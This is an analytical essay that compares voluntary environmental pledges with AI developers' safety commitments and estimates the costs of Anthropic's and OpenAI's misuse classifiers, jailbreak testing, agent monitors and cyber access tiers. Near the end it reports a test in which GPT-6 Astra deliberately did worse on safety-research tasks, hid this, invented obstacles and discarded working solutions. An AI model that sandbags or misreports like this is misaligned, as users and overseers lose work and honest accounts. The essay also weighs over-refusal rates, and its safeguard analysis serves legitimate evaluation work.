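McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, studied which methods members used and whether they kept using them afterwards. They followed about 12,000 plants until 2013, 18 years after the program ended, and used the early invitations to correct for self-selection into the program.

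The EPA most wanted firms to prevent pollution at its source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent with a safer one. After that it preferred recycling, then recovery (burning the waste chemical for energy), then treatment (destroying or stabilising it), and last of all release. The table shows, in percentage points, how much membership raised or lowered a plant's likelihood of using each method for the 17 chemicals.

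| Method | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention at source | +9 | −5 | No clear effect |
| Recycling | +13 | +8 | +20 |
| Recovery | +10 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Treatment | +35 | +31 | +24 |

While the program ran, members used every method more, including for chemicals that it didn't cover. After it ended, they still did more recycling and treatment, but not more prevention. They may have kept their earlier improvements, because the prevention figures record the changes that plants made each year. A plant that switched to a safer solvent in 1993 may still have been using it in 2003.

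The biggest increase was in the use of the method the EPA liked least. The agency had said it would count all reductions equally, and McGuire and colleagues suggest that plants picked the simplest and cheapest way to reach the target. The EPA has no records of these practices from before 1991, so it's harder to rule out that members already differed from other plants.

### Responsible Care and the climate programs

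Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry created after the Bhopal disaster, has a worse record than 33/50. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) summarises the research. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that, in the program's early years, members' emissions rose relative to those of non-members. King and Lenox (2000) concluded that opportunism makes the program difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, which fits the theory of reputation clubs.

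The industry later added certification by outside bodies, but Vidovic and colleagues (2019) found that the program was still ineffective and that certification may have increased members' emissions.

American climate programs didn't achieve much either. In Climate Wise, which the EPA ran from 1993 until about 2000, firms estimated their own emissions, chose how to reduce them and reported on their progress. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih explain in EPA's *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making* that they evaluated the program with particular attention to how firms that joined might differ from those that didn't. They found that members used about as much fuel as similar firms outside the program and slightly more electricity, according to *Resources*. Some members may have cut their own emissions by switching from fuel to electricity. After two years, researchers could no longer detect any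 difference. Climate Challenge, a Department of Energy program to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, was ineffective, according to a study by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000) cited by Zhang and Khanna.

The case studies in Resources also cover Europe and Japan. Estimated effects ranged from zero to 28%, with 33/50 well above the rest. The effects of the energy and climate programs were all below 10%, and typically near 5%. Denmark offered one of the strongest incentives, refunding almost all of a new tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an agreement to become more efficient. Firms that broke the agreement had to repay the money. Even so, the agreements achieved reductions of only 2% to 8%. Across the programs, stronger incentives increased participation more than they changed what each member did.

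Darnall and Sides (2008) combined nine earlier studies of several programs, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*, non-members performed 7.7% better than members on measures such as pollution, recycling and time out of compliance. In programs where members monitored themselves, non-members did 24% better. Darnall's explanation is that without outside checks, some firms take credit for joining and ignore the goals.

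This is a warning for AI safety frameworks, because developers do much of the testing themselves and decide whether the results are good enough. But the evidence that outside checks solve the problem is weaker than it looks from the 24% figure. Programs whose members monitor themselves may also differ from others in many other ways, such as having vaguer goals, and certification doesn't seem to have made Responsible Care effective. An outside checker can also confirm that a firm has the right procedures without checking whether it pollutes less.

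### Public scrutiny and free riding

Zhang and Khanna offer an explanation for why the results vary so much. In their model, a firm that joins a program gains some public goodwill and some relief from regulators, but it also invites people to check whether it's keeping its word. A large polluter that joins and doesn't improve is easy to accuse of greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than it is, which can lead to boycotts, lawsuits and bad publicity. Hardly anyone checks a small polluter, so it can free-ride, taking credit for a joint promise without paying to keep it.

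To test this, they used data on 8,670 plants from 1991 to 1996 to estimate the level of emissions at which plants' decisions about joining changed, which was about 81,000 pounds of the 17 chemicals a year. They then compared plants that joined in the first year with plants that never joined. Members above the threshold released 55% less than they would have outside the program, while members below it released 113% more. On average, membership reduced releases by about 25%, slightly more than the 17% to 21% that Bi and Khanna's estimates imply.

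A mixture like this can produce very different averages, depending on which plants are counted and how they are weighted. For example, if a program's 10 large plants halve their releases from 200 tonnes each and its 90 small plants double theirs from 10 tonnes each, total releases fall by about 3%, from 2,900 tonnes to 2,800. A researcher who studies only the large plants would find a 50% reduction, while one who gives every plant equal weight would find an average increase of 85%.

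The evidence that large members cut more is stronger than the evidence that small ones free-rode. When Zhang and Khanna included plants that joined in later years, large members released 62% less than they would have otherwise, but small members also released 17% less, so the free riding disappeared. The averages are also unstable. The average reduction in this larger group was 43%, but according to Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*, a summary of the version a journal later published, members and non-members didn't differ much on average.

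It's also uncertain whether scrutiny was the cause. Zhang and Khanna inferred how closely the public watched each plant from the plant's emissions, instead of measuring it. Large polluters may have cut more because they had more to cut, or because the EPA gave their companies more attention. Innes and Sam doubt that the wider public noticed who had joined, since even a researcher needed some effort to get the members' names. But they found that firms released less pollution in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which suggests that local pressure mattered.

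I think scrutiny is still the best single explanation, because it accounts for both the successes and the failures.

### Why an average can't show who kept a promise

These studies estimate how much a program changed pollution, not whether its members kept their promises. Suppose a firm promises to cut its releases by 50% and manages only 30%, but would have managed only 10% without the program. The program reduced the firm's pollution even though the firm broke its promise. Another firm might keep a promise to cut releases by 20% only because the whole industry is using less solvent, in which case the program had no effect.

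In 1995, German industry promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% within ten years, and by 2000 it had met most of its commitments. But in the cement industry, the only part with good enough records to check, fuel efficiency was improving at about the same rate as in the previous two decades.

The 33/50 studies also combine everything a firm did into one figure for its releases, or at best sort it into a few broad methods. If a member had promised both a cheap fix, such as sealing leaking valves, and an expensive one, such as rebuilding a production line, its total releases for the year wouldn't show which promise it had kept.

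## Which environmental promises firms kept, and which they dropped

A few studies measure whether firms did the specific things they promised, rather than how much they polluted in total. These studies only partly support the idea that cost determines which promises firms keep. Firms broke some very cheap promises, such as submitting an annual report, and skipped work that would have made them money, such as replacing old office lights. They kept their promises more often when they depended on a regulator that could see what they did.

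### Members that never sent in their reports

In 1994 the EPA launched WasteWise, a program to cut rubbish from businesses and other organisations. Joining was free. A member had to register, set its own goals for reducing waste and report its results each year. In return it got free technical advice and a chance to win an award, and it could advertise its membership whether or not it reported.

Sending in a report costs far less than rebuilding a factory. Yet fewer than half of the members reported for 1995, according to GAO's *Global Warming* (1997), a review of four voluntary climate programs. In 1999 only about 150 members, or roughly 20%, reported. By then the EPA had not expelled any member for failing to report.

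In *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, Delmas and Keller (2005) tried to find out which members reported and why. They sent a questionnaire to all 947 members and got 106 replies, 64 of them from members that were reporting. Reporters therefore made up a much larger share of the sample than of the program.

Delmas and Keller expected experienced members to report more often, because a firm that already tracks its waste has the figures. But in the survey, members with an environmental management system, which is a set of procedures for tracking and reducing a firm's impact, were no more likely to report than other members. Members that had already taken part in local or state waste programs were less likely to report. Delmas and Keller suggest that firms with a management system had already made the easy reductions and didn't want to publish small ones, and that firms from other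 programs had learned that there was no penalty for not reporting.

Members' reasons for joining better predicted whether they would report. Those that had joined to improve their relations with the EPA and to learn about reducing waste were more likely to report, and those that had joined because it was free were less likely to. This makes sense, since the EPA knew who had reported. Members that wanted to impress their neighbours and employees were no more likely to report than others, probably because a neighbour can't easily check whether a firm has reported. Nor were members that had joined to save money, which a firm can do by managing its waste better without reporting to the EPA.

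Members whose chief executive supported the program reported more often. Those that joined in 1999 reported less often, although some of them may not have been members long enough to owe a report. With only 106 replies, all of these results are tentative. Delmas and Keller also did not measure how much work it took to prepare a report. They inferred it from a member's experience, and experienced members should have reported more if that work had been the main obstacle.

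Reporting costs may matter more when a program penalizes companies for not reporting. Members of the United Nations Global Compact promise to follow social and environmental principles, and the program expels those that fail to report on their progress. *Using the Threat of Scrutiny to Make Weak Voluntary Programs* (Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell, 2013) found that companies already able to produce such reports were more likely to join, and companies with a history of misleading disclosures were less likely to. Some firms seem to have stayed out because they would have struggled to keep the promise.

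### Early and late joiners of Climate Challenge

The Department of Energy's Climate Challenge program for electric utilities looked ineffective in its first years. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed 133 utilities until the program ended in 2000 and found that its members behaved in two quite different ways.

The industry had helped create the program to show that a law on greenhouse gases was unnecessary. Each member chose its own commitment for the year 2000 and reported its progress every year. Members could leave at any time and faced no penalty for missing their targets. In the sample, 61 utilities joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 51 never joined.

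Members as a group didn't cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-members did, but early joiners did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the early joiners' cooperation substantive. They call cooperation symbolic when a firm joins but then does no better than outsiders. In their model, a utility that emitted 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour in 1995, the American average, would have emitted 0.418 tons in 2000 if it had joined early. That is an annual fall of 7.5% of the 1995 level, compared with 2.5% for all members together.

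The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the two figures come from separate statistical models and are hard to reconcile. Early joiners made up three-quarters of the members, so if the figures were simple averages, late joiners would have had to raise their emissions rate by about 12% a year to bring the overall figure down to 2.5%.

Before the program began, utilities that joined early had devoted the largest share of their spending to environmental protection, followed by those that never joined and then those that joined late. Further cuts may have been cheaper for firms that had already started, or just as well more expensive because those firms had already made the easy cuts. The figures cover only past spending, so they don't show what a utility's new promise would cost.

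Early joiners also had more to gain. They spent more on dealing with regulators, and their states' members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws. They were more likely to belong to the trade association that had promoted the program. The Department of Energy had suggested that members might later get credit for their cuts if the government limited emissions.

Utilities that joined late may have done so to avoid criticism. In 1995 a nonprofit put one utility, Virginia Power, on its list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined the program. In 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had promised cuts equal to 45% of those the United States had pledged under a UN climate treaty. A utility that joined after that could reasonably expect the program to look successful without its help.

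### Lighting that paid for itself

Green Lights, another EPA program, asked firms to make profitable lighting upgrades. Members promised to survey all their buildings and, within five years, to upgrade the lighting in 90% of the space where doing so was possible and cost-effective. A typical upgrade replaced old fluorescent tubes, and the devices that regulate their current, with more efficient ones.

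The economist Stephen DeCanio analysed 3,673 of these upgrades and found an average return of 36.0% a year, according to Wells and Hoffman in *Are You Throwing Money Away By Following the “2-Year Payback” Rule?* They estimate that a typical company could raise money at about 8.5% a year. At least for these upgrades, keeping the promise therefore earned companies more than it cost, so a company that cared only about profit should have made the upgrades even without a promise.

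Yet GAO reported that members in the program for five years had upgraded only 34% of their upgradable space. Members that joined between 1991 and 1994 missed the EPA's goal of 18% after two years, although those that joined in 1995 exceeded it.

Members probably left a good deal of profitable work undone, since returns could have fallen far below DeCanio's average of 36% and still exceeded 8.5%. Some of the remaining space may not have been worth upgrading, though. The average covers only the upgrades that members chose to make, and they probably started with the most profitable ones. Members had also received $143 million in rebates from electricity companies, and not every building would have qualified for these.

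Wells and Hoffman blame the way companies manage their buildings. In most firms, the department in charge of lighting is expected to keep costs down and has trouble getting money to invest. Such departments often approve a project only if it pays for itself within two years. A $10,000 upgrade would have to save $5,000 a year, a return of about 49% if the equipment lasts ten years, so a project that returned 36% would be rejected. Hoffman had started the program and Wells had run one of its contractors, so both had a reason to blame the members instead of the program. Still, their account does explain how a firm can turn down such a good investment.

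Even a successful program can depend on one person. In 1981 the Louisiana division of Dow Chemical began an annual contest for energy-saving projects that would pay for themselves within a year. The 575 projects that Dow audited had an average return of 204% and together saved $110 million a year. In 1993 the contest's coordinator retired, and Dow disbanded the committee that ran the contest.

Some Green Lights members kept promises that matched their existing plans. GAO interviewed seven organisations that had completed the program, and five said they would have made some or all of the upgrades anyway.

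### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Many companies have set public targets for reducing their greenhouse gas emissions. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Nature Climate Change, 2025), Lu, Kim and Jiang examined what happened to 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020.

| What happened to the target | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The firm met it | 633 | 61% |
| The firm missed it | 88 | 8% |
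| The firm published no outcome | 320 | 31% |

The true failure rate could be between 8%, if all the silent firms met their targets, and 39%, if none did. It is probably well above 8%, because a firm that has met a target has good reason to report it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. In 2020, Finnair left that year's target out of its financial statements. It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

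Missing a target had almost no consequences. Lu and colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure in their reports. Journalists covered three of the failures, all at firms that had acknowledged them. The researchers found no significant effect on share prices, the number of shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or the firms' environmental ratings. Announcements of new targets, however, got wide publicity, and rating agencies viewed them favorably.

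P, the penalty for breaking the promise in the condition C + L ≤ P, was therefore close to zero. A firm that cared only about profit would then meet its target only if doing so cost nothing. Since 61% of firms met theirs, many of the targets must have been very easy, or many firms had other reasons to try. The pandemic also helped some firms by cutting travel and production in 2020. Lu and colleagues did not estimate each firm's cost of reaching its target, so they can't say whether the firms that failed had made the more expensive promises.

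### Leaving a program

A firm can also end a promise by leaving the program. Callery (2021), in *Join In... and Drop Out?*, studied companies that stopped taking part in CDP, an organisation that collects and publishes companies' emissions data. He tested whether a firm's transparency, effort and achievement made it more likely to stay, and found strong effects for transparency and effort.

Firms that had put in more work were less likely to leave, which can fit the cost explanation. Once a firm has hired people and learned to measure its emissions, another year's report is fairly cheap, and quitting wouldn't recover the effort already made. The firms that put in more work may also have cared more about emissions in the first place.

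The most prominent recent withdrawal was from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and it had little to do with the cost of cutting emissions. Members of this UN-backed group, which began in 2021, promised to bring the emissions they finance down to net zero. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily. After Donald Trump won the American presidential election in November 2024, six large American banks quit, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

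The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility in setting their climate targets, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports. The Swiss bank UBS, a founding member, left in August anyway. In October the remaining members voted to end the alliance, and it closed immediately.

A bank could leave without giving up its own climate targets. UBS (2025) said that its ambition to lead on sustainability was unchanged. Membership had exposed banks to political and legal risk that they could remove by resigning, while their individual targets carried much less risk. But those targets may not have required much of the banks. Later that month, the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics reported that none of the banks it had assessed had committed to end all business dedicated to new oil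 and gas fields and new coal capacity, and that 61% had no policy to encourage their most polluting clients to change (*Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds*, 2025).

The alliance's collapse shows that a government can make a joint promise more burdensome after firms have made it, even if the promise itself hasn't changed. We therefore can't tell from it whether banks drop promises that are expensive to carry out.

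### How much of this does cost explain?

Under the cost explanation, firms keep cheap promises and drop expensive ones. A proper test would need data on what each promise cost each firm and whether the firm kept it, but none of these studies has both. The table shows each case's evidence on cost and whether firms behaved as the explanation predicts.

| Promise | Evidence on cost | Did firms behave as predicted? |
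|---|---|---|
| Report waste to the EPA (WasteWise) | Inferred from members' experience | No, most broke a cheap promise |
| Report to the UN Global Compact | Inferred from ability to report | Partly, as firms less able to report tended not to join |
| Cut emissions (Climate Challenge) | Past spending only | Unclear |
| Upgrade lighting (Green Lights) | Measured returns | No, members left profitable work undone |
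| Keep reporting to CDP | Inferred from past effort | Unclear |
| Meet a 2020 climate target | None | Unclear |
| Stay in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance | None | Partly, as banks left when membership became risky |

Only the Green Lights research measured what the promised work itself cost, and its results go against the prediction. But the returns and the share of space that members upgraded come from different datasets, so nobody can check whether the members whose returns were measured skipped their less profitable buildings.

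WasteWise is less of a problem for the theory than it first appears, because under the condition C + L ≤ P, a firm that faces no penalty will break even a promise that takes only an afternoon to keep. Members that cared about the EPA's opinion faced a small penalty for staying silent, and they reported more often. The same reasoning fits the utilities that joined Climate Challenge early, since they depended most on regulators and politicians.

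Green Lights is harder to explain, because C was negative and the condition predicts that firms would do the work without any penalty. But the condition treats a company as a single decision-maker, and the manager who had to find the money and put up with electricians in the office rarely benefited from the savings.

No case clearly shows a firm keeping a promise that cost it more than it expected to gain. The early joiners of Climate Challenge come closest, but nobody knows what their emissions cuts cost, and they hoped future regulators would give them credit for the cuts. The chemical firms that Khanna and Damon studied in the 33/50 program may be another case, but investors seem to have regarded their lower current returns as an investment.

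There is also little evidence on whether firms drop expensive promises, because firms seldom made any. They usually set their own goals, and researchers rarely found out how demanding those goals were. The cases do show that a low cost isn't enough to make a firm keep a promise. Someone inside the company also has to want the work done, or someone outside has to notice if it isn't.

### How cleaning up differs from losing a race

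In all of these cases L, the expected loss from falling behind competitors, was small. A utility that spent money on cleaner power kept its customers, most of whom couldn't buy electricity from anyone else. A firm that replaced its lights could keep selling all its products during the work.

The cost of cutting pollution is also fairly predictable. For example, a power company that plans to spend $20 million a year for five years on cleaner equipment knows roughly what the plan will cost before it makes the promise. If money runs short after two years, the company can stop, having spent $40 million and got some of the benefit, and start again later at a similar price.

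An AI developer can't estimate what a pause like this will cost, because the loss depends on what its rivals release in the meantime, and the customers it loses may not come back when it resumes work. The loss can also be much larger than the cost of the safety measure itself. By contrast, a firm that misses an emissions target because the equipment is too expensive saves only the price of the equipment.

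The environmental record is therefore more relevant to some AI promises than to others. Publishing a risk report or running a set of tests is a bit like reporting to WasteWise, because it takes staff time but needn't slow a company down much. The main danger may be that companies neglect such promises. A conditional pause has no close equivalent in these programs. Firms broke promises even when they had little to lose to competitors, which is a bad sign for pauses but doesn't show how much worse a real race would make things.

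AI developers may also face a larger penalty for missing their commitments. Journalists noticed only three of the 88 missed climate targets, partly because more than a thousand firms had set targets. Only about a dozen companies have published AI safety frameworks, so a reporter or regulator can read all of them.

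## What misuse safeguards cost in products on sale

AI developers have published some of the costs of their misuse safeguards, whereas researchers who studied environmental programs rarely knew what a particular promise cost to keep. The best figures come from Anthropic, which cut the computing needed for its guard against weapons requests by more than 95% within about a year. The cost of turning away legitimate customers is much harder to measure. It is probably highest in cybersecurity, where many people will pay for the same help an attacker wants.

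### How a classifier guard works

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. In the design Anthropic published in 2025, a classifier first scores how dangerous her request looks. If the score is below a threshold, the request goes to the main model. As the model writes its answer, a second classifier scores it, and the system cuts the answer off if that score gets too high. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests like hers.

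The classifiers, which are themselves language models, use computing power and can also delay answers. If an answer takes 20 seconds to write and the classifier can score it only once it is complete, the user sees nothing for 20 seconds. Anthropic's classifier scores each token as it appears, so the user can start reading at once, but a false alarm may stop an answer halfway through.

If a safeguard blocks a customer by mistake, she may complain, and then someone has to read the conversation and decide whether she was right. The company can avoid some of these mistakes by exempting people with a good reason to ask, but first it has to identify them. Those checks take both the customer's and the company's time.

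### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trained its safeguard classifiers. The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of both kinds, and the team trained the classifiers on them. The company can cover a new danger by rewriting the list and retraining the classifiers.

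The team reported that testers failed to break one version of the guard in more than 3,000 hours of trying, and that a different version refused only 0.38% more conversations than the model alone.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and paid out $95,000 in rewards. None of them got answers to all ten test questions about weapons, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product on sale.

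The team then added many more harmless topics to the constitution, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. Refusals fell sharply, as the table shows.

| Version | Weapons covered | Refusals | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 1.74% | 17,400 |
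| Improved | Chemical only | 0.38% more than without the guard | 3,800 more |

The last figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true rate could easily be from 2,100 to 5,500 per million.

The version that guards against chemical weapons misuse needed an estimated 23.7% more computing than the model alone. The team calculated this from the cost of processing each token, assuming an efficient set-up. In automated tests, this version blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

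### How the 2026 version cut the cost

A 23.7% overhead is a lot for a company that answers millions of questions a day. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced it.

They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing power than the older design.

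Next they split the work into two stages. A small classifier screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which decided what to block. A false alarm at the first stage therefore used a little extra computing but didn't cause a refusal. Together with newer classifiers and more efficient software, this cut the computing to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed. The first stage used about 77% of the remaining computing because it still ran on everything.

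After the last change, the first stage needed almost no extra computation, because it reuses work the main model has already done. As a language model writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a danger score. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

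In the finished system, the probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The next table compares the four designs. A serious breach is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the test questions.

| Design | Computing (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Refusals per million | Serious breaches per million test queries |
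|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 730 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 | 8.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 | 5.1 |

Anthropic's finished system reduces compute about 29-fold compared with the older design. Its headline figure of 40-fold is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four.

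These figures compare the guards with each other, not with the model they protect. If the older design added 23.7% to the model's computing, as the 2025 version did, the finished system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the guards and the models they protected had changed in the meantime. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer its customers would pay about $8 million for the guard instead of $237 million.

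Refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of almost nine-tenths, but when they measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073%. Much of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073% may come from the choice of threshold. The 2025 team accepted up to 0.5% more refusals on one public collection of longer chats, while the 2026 team set its version of the older design to refuse 0.1% of a similar collection. The finished system refuses slightly more than the two-stage version.

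The evidence that the finished system is harder to break is also fairly weak. Testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The reduction in computing overhead is much more certain.

### What 500 refusals per million means for users

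A refusal rate of 1% means 10,000 refusals per million requests. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them at a rate of 0.05% and 380,000 at 0.38%.

Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate includes both correct refusals and mistakes. If 100 requests in every million were dangerous and the guard caught all of them, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. Dangerous requests are probably rare, so most refusals may well be mistakes even if the guard is very accurate.

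An average over all users also doesn't show which users are refused most often. Suppose 1% of requests concern chemistry or biology, and all the refusals are among those. The guard would then refuse one in twenty of them, and a chemist who asked twenty questions a day would be refused about once a day. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

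Reviewing appeals could be a small expense for a frontier developer. If users appealed 2% of those 50,000 daily refusals and each appeal took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 21 people working eight hours a day. A service with a broader guard would need more staff. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure for this work in describing these safeguards.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic also ran the finished system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, recording what the system would have blocked without letting it block anything. This is a sensible way to test a safeguard, but it can't show whether users would have complained or switched to another product.

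### What OpenAI restricted on GPT-6 Astra

Cybersecurity safeguards affect far more paying customers. On September 3, 2026, after a delay for safety work, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits. Security researchers write these small programs, which demonstrate how an attacker could use a flaw, to convince software makers that the flaw is serious.

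OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more of these requests and added classifiers around it. It also blocks a wider range of security help for accounts that look risky. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get past a model's safeguards. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

A model can score higher on such a test because it has become better at telling attackers from defenders, or because it refuses more of everything. Anthropic's prototype, for example, was hard to break partly because it turned away nearly half its users. Distinguishing between these explanations also requires the refusal rate on harmless security requests. OpenAI's two launch posts don't give that rate, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra improved on Sol both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding needless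 refusals.

OpenAI warned users that the extra checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including work with no obvious connection to security and long-running tasks carried out by AI agents. It also said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Some of the interruptions come from a second system, which checks whether the model is doing something it has no permission to do. If this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. If a business is using Astra through its own software, the task stops. For example, if a company leaves Astra to move its customer records to a new database overnight and the monitor raises a false alarm at 2 a.m., the staff may arrive to find the job half done.

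OpenAI runs this monitor whenever customers use Astra with tools, such as a web browser, and says it does so "with significant compute cost". It doesn't give a figure in either post. Anthropic's 3.5 can't represent safeguards in general, because a system that checks an agent's reasoning and actions may use much more compute than one that looks for weapons questions.

Safeguards were only one reason some customers had to wait for Astra. OpenAI first offered it to a limited set of businesses and told Fortune (2026) that the slow start would also give it time to add computing capacity for a very large model.

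### Who can apply for wider access

Refusing every advanced security request would make Astra much less useful to the people who protect computer systems, so OpenAI decides which ones to answer partly by who is asking. In April 2026 it opened an earlier version of this arrangement to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to the news site TechRound. In August it expanded the arrangement's successor, Daybreak, and divided it into two tiers.

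Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the usual cybersecurity classifiers, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI has trained specially for security research, including writing exploits. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions, which include proof of identity, monitoring and a legal statement of how the applicant will use the model. From September, individual members also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that proves who they are.

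OpenAI tested how often each model completed requests for advanced security work.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on this test, because Sol's training led it to refuse nearly all the requests anyway. To serve these customers, OpenAI had to train and safety-test another model. So part of the cost of a broad safeguard is building a second product for the people it shuts out. The classifiers probably matter more for everyday defensive work, which this test didn't cover.

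OpenAI first gave Astra to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue. It introduced a specialised version, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on November 5, about two months after the general release.

Checking customers works badly when the developer can't see what they do. Some businesses pay to have the developer keep none of their data. OpenAI's April program restricted access more for these customers and for people who used its models through other companies' platforms, according to TestingCatalog, a site that covers AI products. A hospital that did this to protect its patients' privacy would find it harder to get help defending its network.

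### Complaints from security professionals

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers could block legitimate defensive work, and that security researchers had run into persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had built for them.

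Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that cutting unnecessary refusals helped researchers "preserve momentum". His team had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to finish work in under a day that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI published this as a testimonial, so it is not neutral, and the new model was also more capable, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, his account suggests that a refusal can break a professional's concentration during a long investigation.

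Another complaint concerns who gets through the checks. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026), a developer who also teaches programming, accepts that restricting the most capable security models gives defenders a head start, but objects that the benefit goes mainly to companies that have the resources to complete the paperwork. Those companies rely on free software maintained by volunteers who have no security budget. These volunteers may receive many reports from other people's AI tools without having the same tools to fix the flaws.

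The objection has some force, because a volunteer who maintains one small program may decide that applying isn't worth the trouble. But individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, uses GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also says it works with open-source developers to fix the flaws its models find.

### Whether safeguards lose or attract customers

None of this shows that customers left. OpenAI's announcements about Astra and Daybreak don't include figures for how many customers cancelled because of refusals, or how many chose OpenAI because they trusted its safeguards. A developer has little reason to publish such figures even if it knows them.

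Some indirect evidence suggests that refusals were hurting OpenAI commercially. The company trained a special model to reduce them and presented the improvement as a response to feedback. A company wouldn't normally go to that trouble for customers who didn't matter to its business.

Restricted access can also bring in business. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build the Daybreak models into their own security products and services. A company that doesn't qualify for Daybreak, or doesn't want to apply, may still be able to pay one of these firms to use the models on its behalf, so OpenAI recovers some of the sales it would have lost to its safeguard. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking for ways to sell more security products. The net cost of the restrictions is therefore smaller than an estimate based only on the number of refusals, and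 for some customers it may even be negative.

A count of refusals also leaves out work that a model accepts and then does badly. KIberblick's *GPT-6 Astra bremst bei Safety-Aufgaben* (2026), a German summary of an OpenAI report, describes a test in which OpenAI gave Astra the same coding tasks under two descriptions. Astra met about 16% of the grading criteria when the task looked like work on AI capabilities, but about 10% when it looked like safety research. It usually didn't say that it was holding back, and it sometimes invented obstacles or threw away working solutions. The classifiers didn't cause this, but a customer who got the same treatment would pay for poor work without any change in the refusal rate.

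### Why a guard on cybersecurity costs more than one on weapons

Safeguards against biological weapons cover a small and fairly distinct set of requests. Few honest customers need instructions for making a pathogen more deadly, so a developer loses little revenue by refusing. The harm to the product comes from mistaken refusals of borderline requests, such as a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus enters cells, and engineers can reduce those with better training data.

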